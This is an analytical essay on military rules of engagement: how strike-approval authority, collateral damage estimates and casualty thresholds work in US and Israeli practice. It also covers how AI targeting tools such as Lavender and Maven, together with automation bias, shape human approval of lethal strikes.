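The American system is the best documented. It is based on standing rules from 2005, which were still in force when US Army lawyers described them in a handbook chapter, *Rules of Engagement* (2020). The Department of Defense (2023) has since released a heavily redacted copy.

The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders adapt them to each operation with "supplemental measures" from a numbered list. Measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval. Measures 100 to 199 need approval from a combatant commander, a four-star officer who runs operations in a region such as the Middle East. Subordinate commanders may use the rest unless a superior has withheld them.

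The measures at the top of the list mostly grant permission, while those delegated to subordinates only restrict. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or a superior has limited it, so silence in the rules means yes. As far as the ROE are concerned, a new targeting program is therefore available by default until somebody restricts it. (The redactions hide whether anybody has.)

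*Rules of Engagement* gives the example of unobserved indirect fire, which is artillery fire at a place that nobody on the firing side can see. If the regional commander's rules don't limit it, a task force commander may still do so, and the limit then binds every unit below. The Secretary must be told about such restrictions. Loosening a rule is harder, because a commander who wants a reserved power has to send a request up the chain, and any headquarters on the way may refuse it. A task force commander would not have to ask before shooting back at an attacker, but in one sample message in the released rules, that commander asks a four-star superior for permission to use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect staff and buildings from crime.

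### Self-defence

Under the standing rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. No superior can take this right away, but unit commanders can limit how individual soldiers under them defend themselves. Hostile intent means the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The rules allow hostile intent to be assessed "at any level", so anyone from a general to a private may have to judge it.

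Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise forces to defend foreign partners. But once they have, the judgment about a particular threat is likely to fall to whoever is watching it.

Once an enemy force has been declared hostile, US troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. A soldier who previously had to judge what a person was doing now has to establish who the person is, which is much closer to what target-recognition software does. By making this declaration, an official far from the battlefield can greatly enlarge the role of such software without mentioning it.

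The supplemental measures apply to force used to accomplish a mission and do not limit a unit's self-defence. How a commander classifies a strike therefore helps determine who must approve it. The line between the two kinds of force is not always clear, as *Rules of Engagement* acknowledges, and can look different at different levels of command. Corn argues in *Should the best offense ever be a good defense?* that the self-defence rules rest on a mistaken foundation, and treats service members who use force as agents of the state rather than independent actors. On that view, a government has more reason to regulate a captain's self-defence than the standing rules suggest.

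### Estimating civilian casualties

For most planned air and artillery strikes, the level of approval depends partly on a calculation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) reduces it to five questions, which in plainer words are:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
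3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and do the ROE send the decision up a level?

Positive identification is a finding, based on observation and analysis, that the target is what the attacker thinks it is. The targeting process stops without this finding, which can come from human sight, electronic signals or automated recognition. The definition sets no minimum percentage of certainty.

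An analyst then draws a circle around the target, wide enough at first to cover the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If the circle contains nothing that needs protection, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst tries to shrink the circle by restricting the attack, for example to a guided bomb, then to a particular warhead, then to a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target. At the first three levels of analysis, the analyst aims for less than a 10% chance that the weapon would seriously wound an unprotected person standing in the open. The fourth level covers damage to nearby buildings. Each restriction protects civilians but may make the attack more dangerous for the crew or less likely to work.

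If a problem remains, the analyst estimates casualties at the fifth level. The estimate is roughly the building's floor area multiplied by the number of people expected per 1,000 square feet, and then by the share of them likely to become casualties. A house with three floors, each 50 feet by 40, has 6,000 square feet. With one person per 1,000 square feet and half of them likely to become casualties (both figures are invented), the estimate is three. If two-thirds of the residents go out during the day, it falls to one.

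The commander compares this estimate with the civilian casualty threshold, which American documents call the non-combatant cut-off value. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it the "primary decision aid" for deciding whether a strike may go ahead and who may approve it. A strike with a high estimate went to a special review for sensitive targets unless orders had delegated the approval. The threshold is neither a quota nor a legal limit. A strike below it can still be unlawful if the target has little military value, and a general may lawfully approve some strikes above it. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon told the reporter Charlie Savage that American procedures are often stricter than the law of war requires.

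The estimate leaves out people who happen to be walking or driving past, unless somebody could have predicted their presence. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off ammunition stored in a cellar. Tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon need no formal estimate. The instruction warns staffs never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". Defense Daily reported a proposal to check the model against actual results, in case it systematically predicts too many casualties or too few.

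Misidentified targets are a larger weakness. They cause most collateral damage incidents, according to a footnote in the instruction. If software classifies a family's van as a rocket launcher, the casualty estimate leaves out the family because the analyst takes them for enemy soldiers. The worst mistakes can therefore have the lowest estimates, which keep the decision at a low level of command. Misclassification undermined the Patriot crews' rules in much the same way in 2003.

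The Pentagon removed numerical thresholds from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported, and officials later discussed whether to restore them or replace them with something non-numerical. Casualty estimates continue, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) course syllabus dated August still includes an estimation worksheet and the same series of instructions. The 2018 change does not obviously prevent a commander from putting a number in the orders for a particular operation.

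### Planned and sudden targets

Target engagement authority works differently when there is time to plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, separates deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting.

In deliberate targeting, staffs nominate targets, check the intelligence, choose weapons, estimate the damage and put the results on a ranked list. The joint force commander approves the list or delegates its approval. Lawyers and intelligence agencies have several chances to object before a strike.

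Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. Its steps are to find the target, fix its position, track it, decide how to attack it, attack, and assess the result. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the first two steps can happen almost together, and the approval process can be "much abbreviated".

The casualty estimate is also shorter. A forward observer, an aircrew or a soldier who directs aircraft can make a "field" estimate, typically by radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described this as a "degraded mode" that carries more risk. At least one person in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, but that person doesn't have to make the estimate.

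For targets that are both urgent and important, the manual recommends giving authority to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crew. It also recommends deciding as much as possible beforehand, including how much risk to civilians and friendly forces the commander will accept. In a sudden strike, then, much of the decision may have been made hours or weeks earlier, and the person on the radio is often checking whether the case fits what the commander has already decided.

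Better software could support moving decisions either down or up the chain. If a captain's tablet combines every drone feed in the area, the captain may have the best information. But the same software can also send those feeds to the general's headquarters, which has a lawyer on hand.

Allies draw the line between planned and sudden strikes differently. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy said that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during the execution phase. The American instruction calls for identification while staffs develop a target and again before the attack. In a later edition of the NATO doctrine, the United States reserved the right to follow its own doctrine because NATO defines "target" more broadly. These are small differences on paper, but an officer using an ally's software may have to resolve them quickly. In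 The Cove's ninety-second case, the software belongs to a partner, and the Australian commander has to ask a legal officer, who has thirty seconds to advise, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

One remedy is a common vocabulary. The British naval officer Alan Cole and colleagues wrote a handbook for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, that any country can use to draft or teach ROE. US Army lawyers suggest going through such rules one by one with allies before an exercise to find out where they agree. This would show the allies where their thresholds differ, though it would not remove the differences.

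### One target under three sets of rules

Suppose a decision-support system finds a lorry-mounted rocket launcher in drone video and gives it a confidence score of 0.92. The launcher is parked beside the three-storey house described above, so the estimate for a strike is three civilian casualties. The launcher is within range of an allied battalion and may drive away in 20 minutes. A captain nearby is watching the video, and the captain's general is 60 kilometres away with a lawyer and a certified analyst.

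| | Rules A | Rules B | Rules C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian casualties a captain may accept | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| May US troops defend the allied battalion? | No | No | Yes |
| Software's recommendation | Launcher, 0.92 | Launcher, 0.92 | Launcher, 0.92 |
| Casualty estimate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Who approves the strike | The general | The captain | The captain, if the launcher seems about to fire; otherwise the general |

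These rules are much simpler than real ones, but they show how a small change can move a decision from a general to a captain. A and B differ by one number, which is zero in A and five in B. The software, the video and the danger to the people in the house are the same, and a human makes the final decision in both cases. Under A, the general can ask the lawyer whether the launcher is worth the risk, or ask the analyst for a smaller bomb. Under B, the captain can ask them only if there is time and someone answers the radio. Under C, the threshold is as strict as in A, but a captain who concludes that the launcher is about to fire can act alone.

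Who can approve a strike depends on the estimate as much as on the threshold. If the software marks the house as empty, perhaps because nobody has gone in or out for a day, the estimate drops to zero and the captain may approve the strike even under Rules A. The software, or whoever supplied its assumptions about houses, has then moved the decision down the chain without any commander changing the rules.

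Thresholds also determine how much work reaches the general. Suppose the system nominates 100 targets a day, of which 60 have an estimate of zero, 25 have one to five and 15 have more. If the general spends 15 minutes on each case, the reviews take ten hours a day under Rules A and less than four under Rules B. Such software is meant to increase the number of nominations, and if it doubled them, the reviews under Rules A would take 20 hours a day. The general could appoint deputies, leave targets unattacked, spend less time on each case or raise the captain's limit. Faster nomination therefore creates pressure to delegate, even if nobody has decided that captains should have more authority.

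### Who should approve?

The arguments for letting the captain decide are speed and local knowledge. The launcher may be gone before the general has read the file, and its next salvo could kill people. The captain may also have information that the general and the software lack, such as that people moved into the cellar of the supposedly empty house when the shelling began. Delegation can therefore save civilians as well as soldiers. It also fits mission command. The US standing rules describe ROE as a tool that "can never substitute for" commanders' sound judgment, and Army lawyers advise drafters to keep tactics out of ROE.

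Reserving the decision has other advantages. A general sees strikes across the whole front and can treat similar cases alike, while captains deciding separately may value the same launcher differently. The general is also more likely to know that the government is negotiating a ceasefire, or that a nearby strike killed civilians the day before. Higher headquarters have lawyers and certified analysts, and their staff are usually not under fire.

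A higher rank does not guarantee a more cautious decision. Thresholds normally let senior officers accept more civilian casualties than junior ones, and a tired general with 40 files may look at each one less carefully than a captain with one. As a compromise, The Cove's article proposes that a second person must agree to AI recommendations above a set level of risk, and that the unit's procedures must state that person's rank and the longest delay allowed. This would work best if the second person had different information from the first, because two officers looking at the same screen may well make the same mistake.

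If there is time, the general should probably decide whether to strike the launcher, because three civilian casualties would be a serious harm and a lawyer and an analyst are available. If the launcher is visibly preparing to fire, the argument for letting the captain decide is much stronger. The casualty estimate alone does not distinguish these two cases well, which is a reason to include time and threat in the rules as well.

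### US strikes in Iraq and Syria

The United States moved strike approval down in stages during its air war against Islamic State. In April 2016, USA Today reported that commanders had been able since the previous autumn to approve some strikes that risked up to 10 civilian casualties, on a sliding scale that depended partly on the target's value. Authority had also shifted from Central Command, under a four-star general, to the three-star general leading the campaign, Sean MacFarland. (Reports from Gaza describe much higher Israeli thresholds.)

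MacFarland's successor, Stephen Townsend, went further in December 2016, during the battle for Mosul. His directive let American officers advising Iraqi units near the front call in air strikes without going through a command centre in Baghdad, according to the Associated Press. In May 2017, Defense Secretary James Mattis said that President Trump had delegated authority to the right level, and that US-backed forces would now surround Islamic State's fighters instead of pushing them from place to place. He also said that the ROE had not changed. That can be true in a narrow sense, because a commander can hand an existing power to a lower rank without changing what it allows.

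Civilian deaths rose sharply in 2017, and critics blamed delegation. In the best-known case, on March 17, an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers on it. The building collapsed, and at least 105 civilians died. US investigators concluded that explosives Islamic State had put in the building caused the collapse, and that the strike's planners did not know civilians were sheltering inside. Some residents and rescue workers disputed the account of the explosives.

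If the investigators were right, the rank of the approving officer may have made little difference. The standard estimate leaves out secondary explosions and people nobody knows are there, so a general with the same information would probably have received the same low figure. A slower process might have helped if it had included another day of watching the building, but that would have been difficult for an officer of any rank to arrange on a crowded battlefield with Iraqi soldiers under fire.

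Better evidence about delegation comes from Syria, where the problem was how a special operations unit classified its strikes. The New York Times reported in November 2021 that by the end of 2018 the unit was describing about 80% of its air strikes as self-defence, according to an Air Force officer who had reviewed them. That label let the unit act quickly and skip much of the usual checking, even when the fighting was some way off and the people in danger were Syrian allies. A second Times article reported that Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had seen the classified data, found that the unit's strikes harmed civilians at ten times the rate of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan.

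One of the self-defence strikes hit a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz on March 18, 2019. A US Army review led by General Michael Garrett concluded in 2022 that the strike had killed 52 enemy fighters and four civilians. Garrett found that the ground commander had not broken the ROE or the law of war, but had relied on information that turned out not to be fully accurate.

These accounts show that approval moved down the chain of command and that one unit came to rely heavily on an exception to the normal process. They do not show how many deaths resulted from delegation. At about the same time, the fighting moved into the crowded streets of western Mosul and then Raqqa, and the tactic of encirclement that Mattis announced can trap civilians along with fighters. Either change could have raised the death toll under the old rules too. To isolate the effect of delegation, a researcher would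 need to compare similar strikes in similar neighbourhoods approved at different levels, but most of the necessary records are classified. Lewis's comparison is suggestive, but Syria differed from Afghanistan in more than its approval rules.

The self-defence label seems to have weakened the other safeguards, since a threshold of zero has little effect if four in five strikes are exempt from it.

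### American changes since 2025

In 2022 the Biden administration moved some decisions back up the chain by generally requiring the President's approval before US forces attacked a suspected terrorist outside a conventional war zone. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Hegseth had reversed much of this by easing the limits on commanders' authority to approve air strikes and special operations raids in such places. That September he told generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

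CBS reported the direction of the change but no casualty threshold, so the public cannot compare it with the 2016 figure of 10. The effects of the change would depend partly on how many targets are nominated. If AI designates more targets, as the Pentagon's reported April 2026 doctrine implies, more nominations will reach whichever rank now approves them.

A military operation that did not involve AI shows how quickly authority can pass from one person to another. On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government accused of carrying drugs. Two people survived the first strike, and a later strike killed them. The White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to carry out the strikes, and that Bradley had acted within his authority in ordering the later one. Hegseth said he had watched the first strike live but not the second. Many legal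 scholars considered the killing of the survivors unlawful.

### Why the rules are secret

ROE are mostly secret because an enemy who knew them could exploit them. Rocket crews who learned that an estimate above five sends the decision on a strike to a distant general could park beside larger houses, and pilots who knew exactly which manoeuvres count as hostile intent could stop just short of them. The released copy of the American standing rules blanks out most of its indicators of hostile intent and nearly all of its supplemental measures. In its covering letter, the Department of Defense cited the need to protect military plans, weapons systems and operations.

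A measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified, but the two together are at least "confidential". Soldiers usually carry a pocket card with a short unclassified summary of the rules. Because the rules can change during an operation, Army lawyers suggest printing each new version on card of a different colour and destroying the old ones.

Governments have political reasons for secrecy too. Many people would read a published threshold of 10 as permission to kill 10 civilians, whatever lawyers said about its purpose, and a published threshold of zero would give the enemy a reason to hide among civilians. Allies might also discover that they disagree about what they will tolerate.

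Some of this material need not be secret. France put its collateral damage doctrine online, in CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), whereas the American instruction was marked as not approved for public release and came out through a freedom of information request. The method reveals fairly little about a particular war. The sensitive parts are the thresholds, the ranks assigned to them and the exceptions, which an inspector would need to find out who was actually allowed to decide.

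## When a person approves a machine's recommendation

Rules of engagement determine who may approve a strike, and decision-support software increasingly filters which possible strikes that person sees. The person can still reject any recommendation, so an army that uses the software can truthfully claim that a human approved every attack, whether the approval involved an hour of checking or a single click.

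The fullest public accounts come from Israel's war in Gaza and concern two systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender deals with people. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) rests mainly on the same six officers, so it is not independent confirmation. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The Israeli military's own description (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026) contradicts much of what these officers said.

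### From phone records to an air strike

According to +972 Magazine's sources, a strike on a suspected low-ranking fighter went roughly like this:

1. Data scientists trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The program compared most people in Gaza with those members and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.
3. Somebody chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets.
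4. An intelligence officer checked the name.
5. Officers entered it in a tracking program, such as one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the person seemed to be at home.
6. They estimated how many civilians were in the house and compared the figure with the limit in force.
7. An officer authorised the attack, and the air force bombed the house.

The IDF describes the human role differently. It says an analyst treats the software's output as a lead, independently examines the evidence behind it, and decides whether the person or building meets the legal definition of a target. A second intelligence officer has to approve that finding. An operational commander then hears from other specialists and decides whether to strike. On this account, three people have a real chance to stop a mistake, and nobody may rely on the software alone.

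### Choices made before anyone sees a name

The Israeli army needed Lavender because it had widened its definition of a "human target." In earlier wars, +972 Magazine reports, the term meant a senior commander, and officers could research a few dozen of them one by one. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to include every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who most of them were.

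The program learned from labelled examples what a fighter looks like in the data. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A program trained that way will tend to give high scores to anyone whose phone calls resemble a rescue worker's, and an officer looking at a name and a score cannot tell whether that is why the score is high.

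It is less clear which features raised a score. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, suggests using features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. The book does not mention Lavender, so it shows how the commander thought about such systems but may not describe this one. If Lavender used those features, they would have become much less informative once the war drove most of Gaza's people from their homes.

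The cut-off determines how many names the system lists. One officer told The Guardian that the total depended on "where you set the bar", and that the system began listing police officers and civil defence staff when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. Suppose 100 people score above 90, and 90 of them are fighters. Another 150 score between 80 and 90, of whom 90 are fighters and 60, or 40%, are not. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 doubles the fighters on the list from 90 to 180, but raises the number of people wrongly listed from 10 to 70. An approver who has heard that the system is 90% accurate will not know that the error rate has risen unless someone repeats the accuracy check at the new cut-off.

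The best-known figure about Lavender comes from a check about two weeks into the war. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred names, found that 90% were correct, and received permission to use the lists wholesale. The sample was large enough, but the staff checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than being a fighter, and the cut-off for inclusion changed afterwards. If the 90% had held for the whole list, which peaked at 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The true number may have been higher. Pre-war American and Israeli estimates quoted by The Guardian put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, so at least 7,000 of the 37,000 would have had to be Islamic Jihad members, new recruits or mistakes.

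If a daily quota is fixed and there aren't enough strong candidates to fill it, the cut-off has to drop. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. A source from an earlier +972 investigation, quoted by Common Dreams, said of the Gospel that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", and that output had risen from 50 targets a year to as many as 100 in a day. One of Abraham's officers said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

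A fairly junior person could also make a very consequential decision. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it a serious decision and remarked that "such decisions were not made at high levels." Under a doctrine of mission command, this would count as initiative. Whoever authorised the later strikes held the formal authority, but many of those cases would never have reached them if this officer had not added the names.

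### Twenty seconds

The officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly listening for a man's voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check covered only identity, and a separate review of expected civilian casualties had to follow. It could not catch what B. called a common mistake, in which a fighter gave his phone to his son or brother, because the new user was also a man. A display of recent changes in how the phone was used might have given B. something to question.

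At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. According to Kingsley, officers sometimes checked more carefully by trying to trace the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Doing that once for each name would take over 37,000 hours, or about a month for 100 people working 12 hours a day.

The pace of bombing alone did not require such short checks. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported in mid-December that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets since October 7, or about 320 a day. Forty people working eight-hour shifts could have spent an hour checking each one. Kingsley writes of hundreds of intelligence officers searching for targets. Strikes came in bursts, and many names the army checked never led to a strike, so the real workload was heavier than this estimate. Still,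 the army had some choice about how to use its staff, and it assigned many of them to find more targets.

### What the Israeli military denies

| Claim | Who makes it | Israeli military's position | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 suspected fighters | Four officers, in +972 Magazine | No kill list exists; Lavender is a database | Disputed; the total moved with the cut-off |
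| An approver spent about 20 seconds on a name | One officer, on his own practice | Analysts must examine each case independently | Disputed; not a measured average |
| About 10% of marked people were mistakes | Officers citing an internal sample | Rejects the figures as baseless | The sample is unpublished |
| In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough | Three officers, to Kingsley | Never policy; superiors would have overruled it | Two investigations report it; extent unknown |
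| From October 7, mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians per strike | Kingsley, from orders checked with officers | Confirms that the rules changed; says that they were lawful | Well supported |

The military and the officers disagree much less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what people did. A directive can require independent examination while a tired unit skips it. Kingsley found that some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, while others accepted the listing. So in one unit the soldier listening in effectively decided who was a militant, and in another whoever had set the cut-off did, although both units had the same software and written rules.

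The IDF's reply to The Guardian, which denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decision. The military has been more open about how many targets it produces. In November 2023 it acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a New Yorker article held by the AI Incident Database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny producing targets on a large scale.

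The officers' accounts also have gaps. Abraham's sources said the wholesale approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior fighters happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. It is unlikely that both are right. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems, but that the evidence suggests a preference for speed over accuracy.

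Some of the officers defended the software. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This argument is serious because human judgment may be worse than usual after a massacre, and a program has no desire for revenge. But people in the same state of mind chose the target categories, the cut-off and the civilian casualty threshold.

### The order of October 7

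At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, while fighting continued inside the country, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians. According to Kingsley, Israeli rules set four limits on expected civilian deaths: zero, five, ten and 20. Before the war, the limit was often zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more. The order made 20 the standard limit, including for attacks on the lowest-ranking fighters while they were at home. Senior commanders had to approve a strike only if it was too close to a sensitive site, such as a school or clinic, or exceeded the limit. A few times, they approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians.

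A second order, on October 8, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials described the limit as a cap, but Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later.

From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. The rules had tightened again by late January 2024, although mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that put ten or fewer civilians at risk. +972 Magazine's sources remember the limit for junior fighters as 15 or 20 at first, then five, then higher again. The accounts differ on dates and numbers, but both describe a tightening. The military told the Times that its rules had changed because the war was unprecedented,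 and that it had followed the law throughout.

Officers often lacked time to watch a building, so they used a model to estimate how many civilians were inside. The model divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. If it showed that 80% of a neighbourhood's residents had left, officers typically assumed that 80% of a given building's residents had left too.

On November 16, 2023, a strike aimed at a tunnel destroyed the Malaka family's house in a largely emptied part of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If 80% of the area's residents had left (an invented figure), the model would give an estimate of three people in the house, well within the number a mid-ranking officer could approve. According to two survivors, 52 people were inside, because relatives had moved in for shelter. At least 42 died. A better estimate would have sent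 the decision to a much more senior officer, and might have stopped the strike. Starting that month, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was dangerously inaccurate.

Even a correct estimate could go out of date. Eight officers said hours often passed between the check and the bombing. In one case seven hours passed, and the strike killed two women after the target had left.

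### Seconds per decision

Public figures for the American system, Maven, come mainly from its use by the XVIII Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, that the corps had set itself a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. The goal does not show that anyone sustained that rate in combat. The average time available for each recommendation, in seconds, is the number of approvers times 3,600, divided by the number of recommendations per hour.

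| Approvers | 100 recommendations an hour | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 5 | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 1 | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The corps' cell of 20 people, which did work that had once taken 2,000, would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision if all 20 only approved targets. But some of them have to run the sensors and communicate with the gun crews. If five hold target engagement authority, the average falls to 18 seconds, slightly less than B. reported in Israel.

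These figures are averages, and in war recommendations arrive unevenly. If half of an hour's 100 recommendations arrive within five minutes, a single approver has six seconds for each, instead of the hourly average of 36. An approver who has three minutes may also use only two seconds. The arithmetic therefore gives only the maximum time an approver can spend on a decision.

Approving targets faster does not always mean thinking less about each one. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that a targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. An officer who used to spend 90 seconds of the two minutes finding the right video and copying coordinates had only 30 seconds left to think, and may now have more. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84%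 of the time, while the software managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Current software is probably much better, but at that time the army was speeding up its soldiers to keep pace with software that was less accurate than they were.

Training data matter for Maven as they do for Lavender. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition was first trained on footage of Afghanistan and was of little use for monitoring refugee movements when Russia invaded Ukraine. Developers then added satellite images of Ukraine. Someone approving recommendations in the first weeks of a new war may not know whether developers have added images of the area yet.

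### The 2026 campaign against Iran

Several news organisations reported in early 2026 that the US military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. According to ARI, which relies on that reporting, the software included Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven. In March, during the controversy, Admiral Cooper gave his assurance that humans make the final decisions.

The claim that AI made the campaign faster has weaker support. ARI writes that automated targeting allowed a tempo that human staffs could not have sustained, but its source is a podcast discussion among analysts. It also refers to recent reports that AI had sped up target generation, but the footnote cites an article from 2014 and a report from 2016. The claim is plausible, given what Maven is for. But an air force can also strike quickly because its staff spent years preparing a target list, and telling the two causes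 apart would require internal records.

ARI refers to documented targeting errors, and on March 11 a group of senators wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. ARI does not show that AI nominated the school. If a human analyst had left an old building in a database, the effective decision to strike it may have come years before the war. If the software misread an image, the decision came when somebody approved that reading. An investigation would have to establish which of these happened before anyone could tell whether a longer review would have saved the people inside. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts had the capacity to check the recommendations, and it does not give the number of recommendations per hour or the number of approvers.

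The software behind the recommendations can also change during a war. According to The Cove, an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on February 27, 2026, and the dispute then went to court. An officer who has learned which mistakes one model tends to make would have to learn them anew for its replacement.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call undue reliance on a machine's advice "automation bias". They can measure it by asking people to make a decision alone, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how many change their decision to match it.

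In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had students and online participants make decisions about simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice, and they could change it. The robot disagreed at random, but people reversed their choice in about two-thirds of the cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

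*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short introductory course could make soldiers trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice, although the participants were members of the public.

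Medical professionals have used such software for decades. A review by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that wrong advice from it raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors were wrong in 20% of cases on their own, they would be wrong in about 25% with bad advice. This effect is much smaller than the robot's in Holbrook's study, but doctors know their field, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of some pictures.

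None of these experiments tested serving officers who approve strikes, and it is hard to guess whether officers would do better or worse. Military training may help people spot errors, but Hawley found that it taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Participants in a laboratory are not under rocket fire, have no superior shouting for more targets, and do not expect to explain a death to a court. The researchers also know the right answers, so they can tell when a participant is wrong. In Gaza, according to Kingsley, the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so officers could seldom find out when their estimates had been wrong.

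Agreeing with a machine can be sound judgment rather than bias. If the software is right 90% of the time and an officer's quick look is right 70% of the time, an officer who always follows the software will make fewer mistakes than one who always follows his own view. The quick look can still be useful as a veto. If such software marks 100 people as fighters, 90 are fighters and 10 are not. An independent check that is right 70% of the time would clear seven of the 10 non-fighters, but would also let 27 fighters go. A commander who is mainly worried about killing the wrong people may accept that trade, while one with a daily quota will see 27 missed targets. The check works only if it is independent, so the officer needs evidence other than the software's score.

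### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI argues that people can understand almost nothing about a situation in less than three seconds and gain little after about seven. It calls five seconds a bare minimum that would need support from training and well-designed displays.

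The minimum would hardly affect the practices described above. It permits 720 approvals an hour for each person, so two people could meet the XVIII Airborne Corps' goal of 1,000. B.'s 20 seconds were four times the minimum. The rule may not cover such cases, because it concerns autonomous engagements, and a strike that a person approves on a program's recommendation may not count as one.

A five-second pause also fits badly with ARI's own evidence. The paper argues that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, twice the length of the pause, operators cannot process and override a recommendation, so automatic and manual modes become indistinguishable. Its main example is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but Patriot is the sort of defensive system that the proposal would probably exempt. Time was also not the only problem in those shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept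 launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before they fired. When a tactical director later ordered launchers to be made ready, the system fired automatically at the F/A-18. He either did not know or had forgotten that his order would have this effect, and a five-second pause would not have corrected that.

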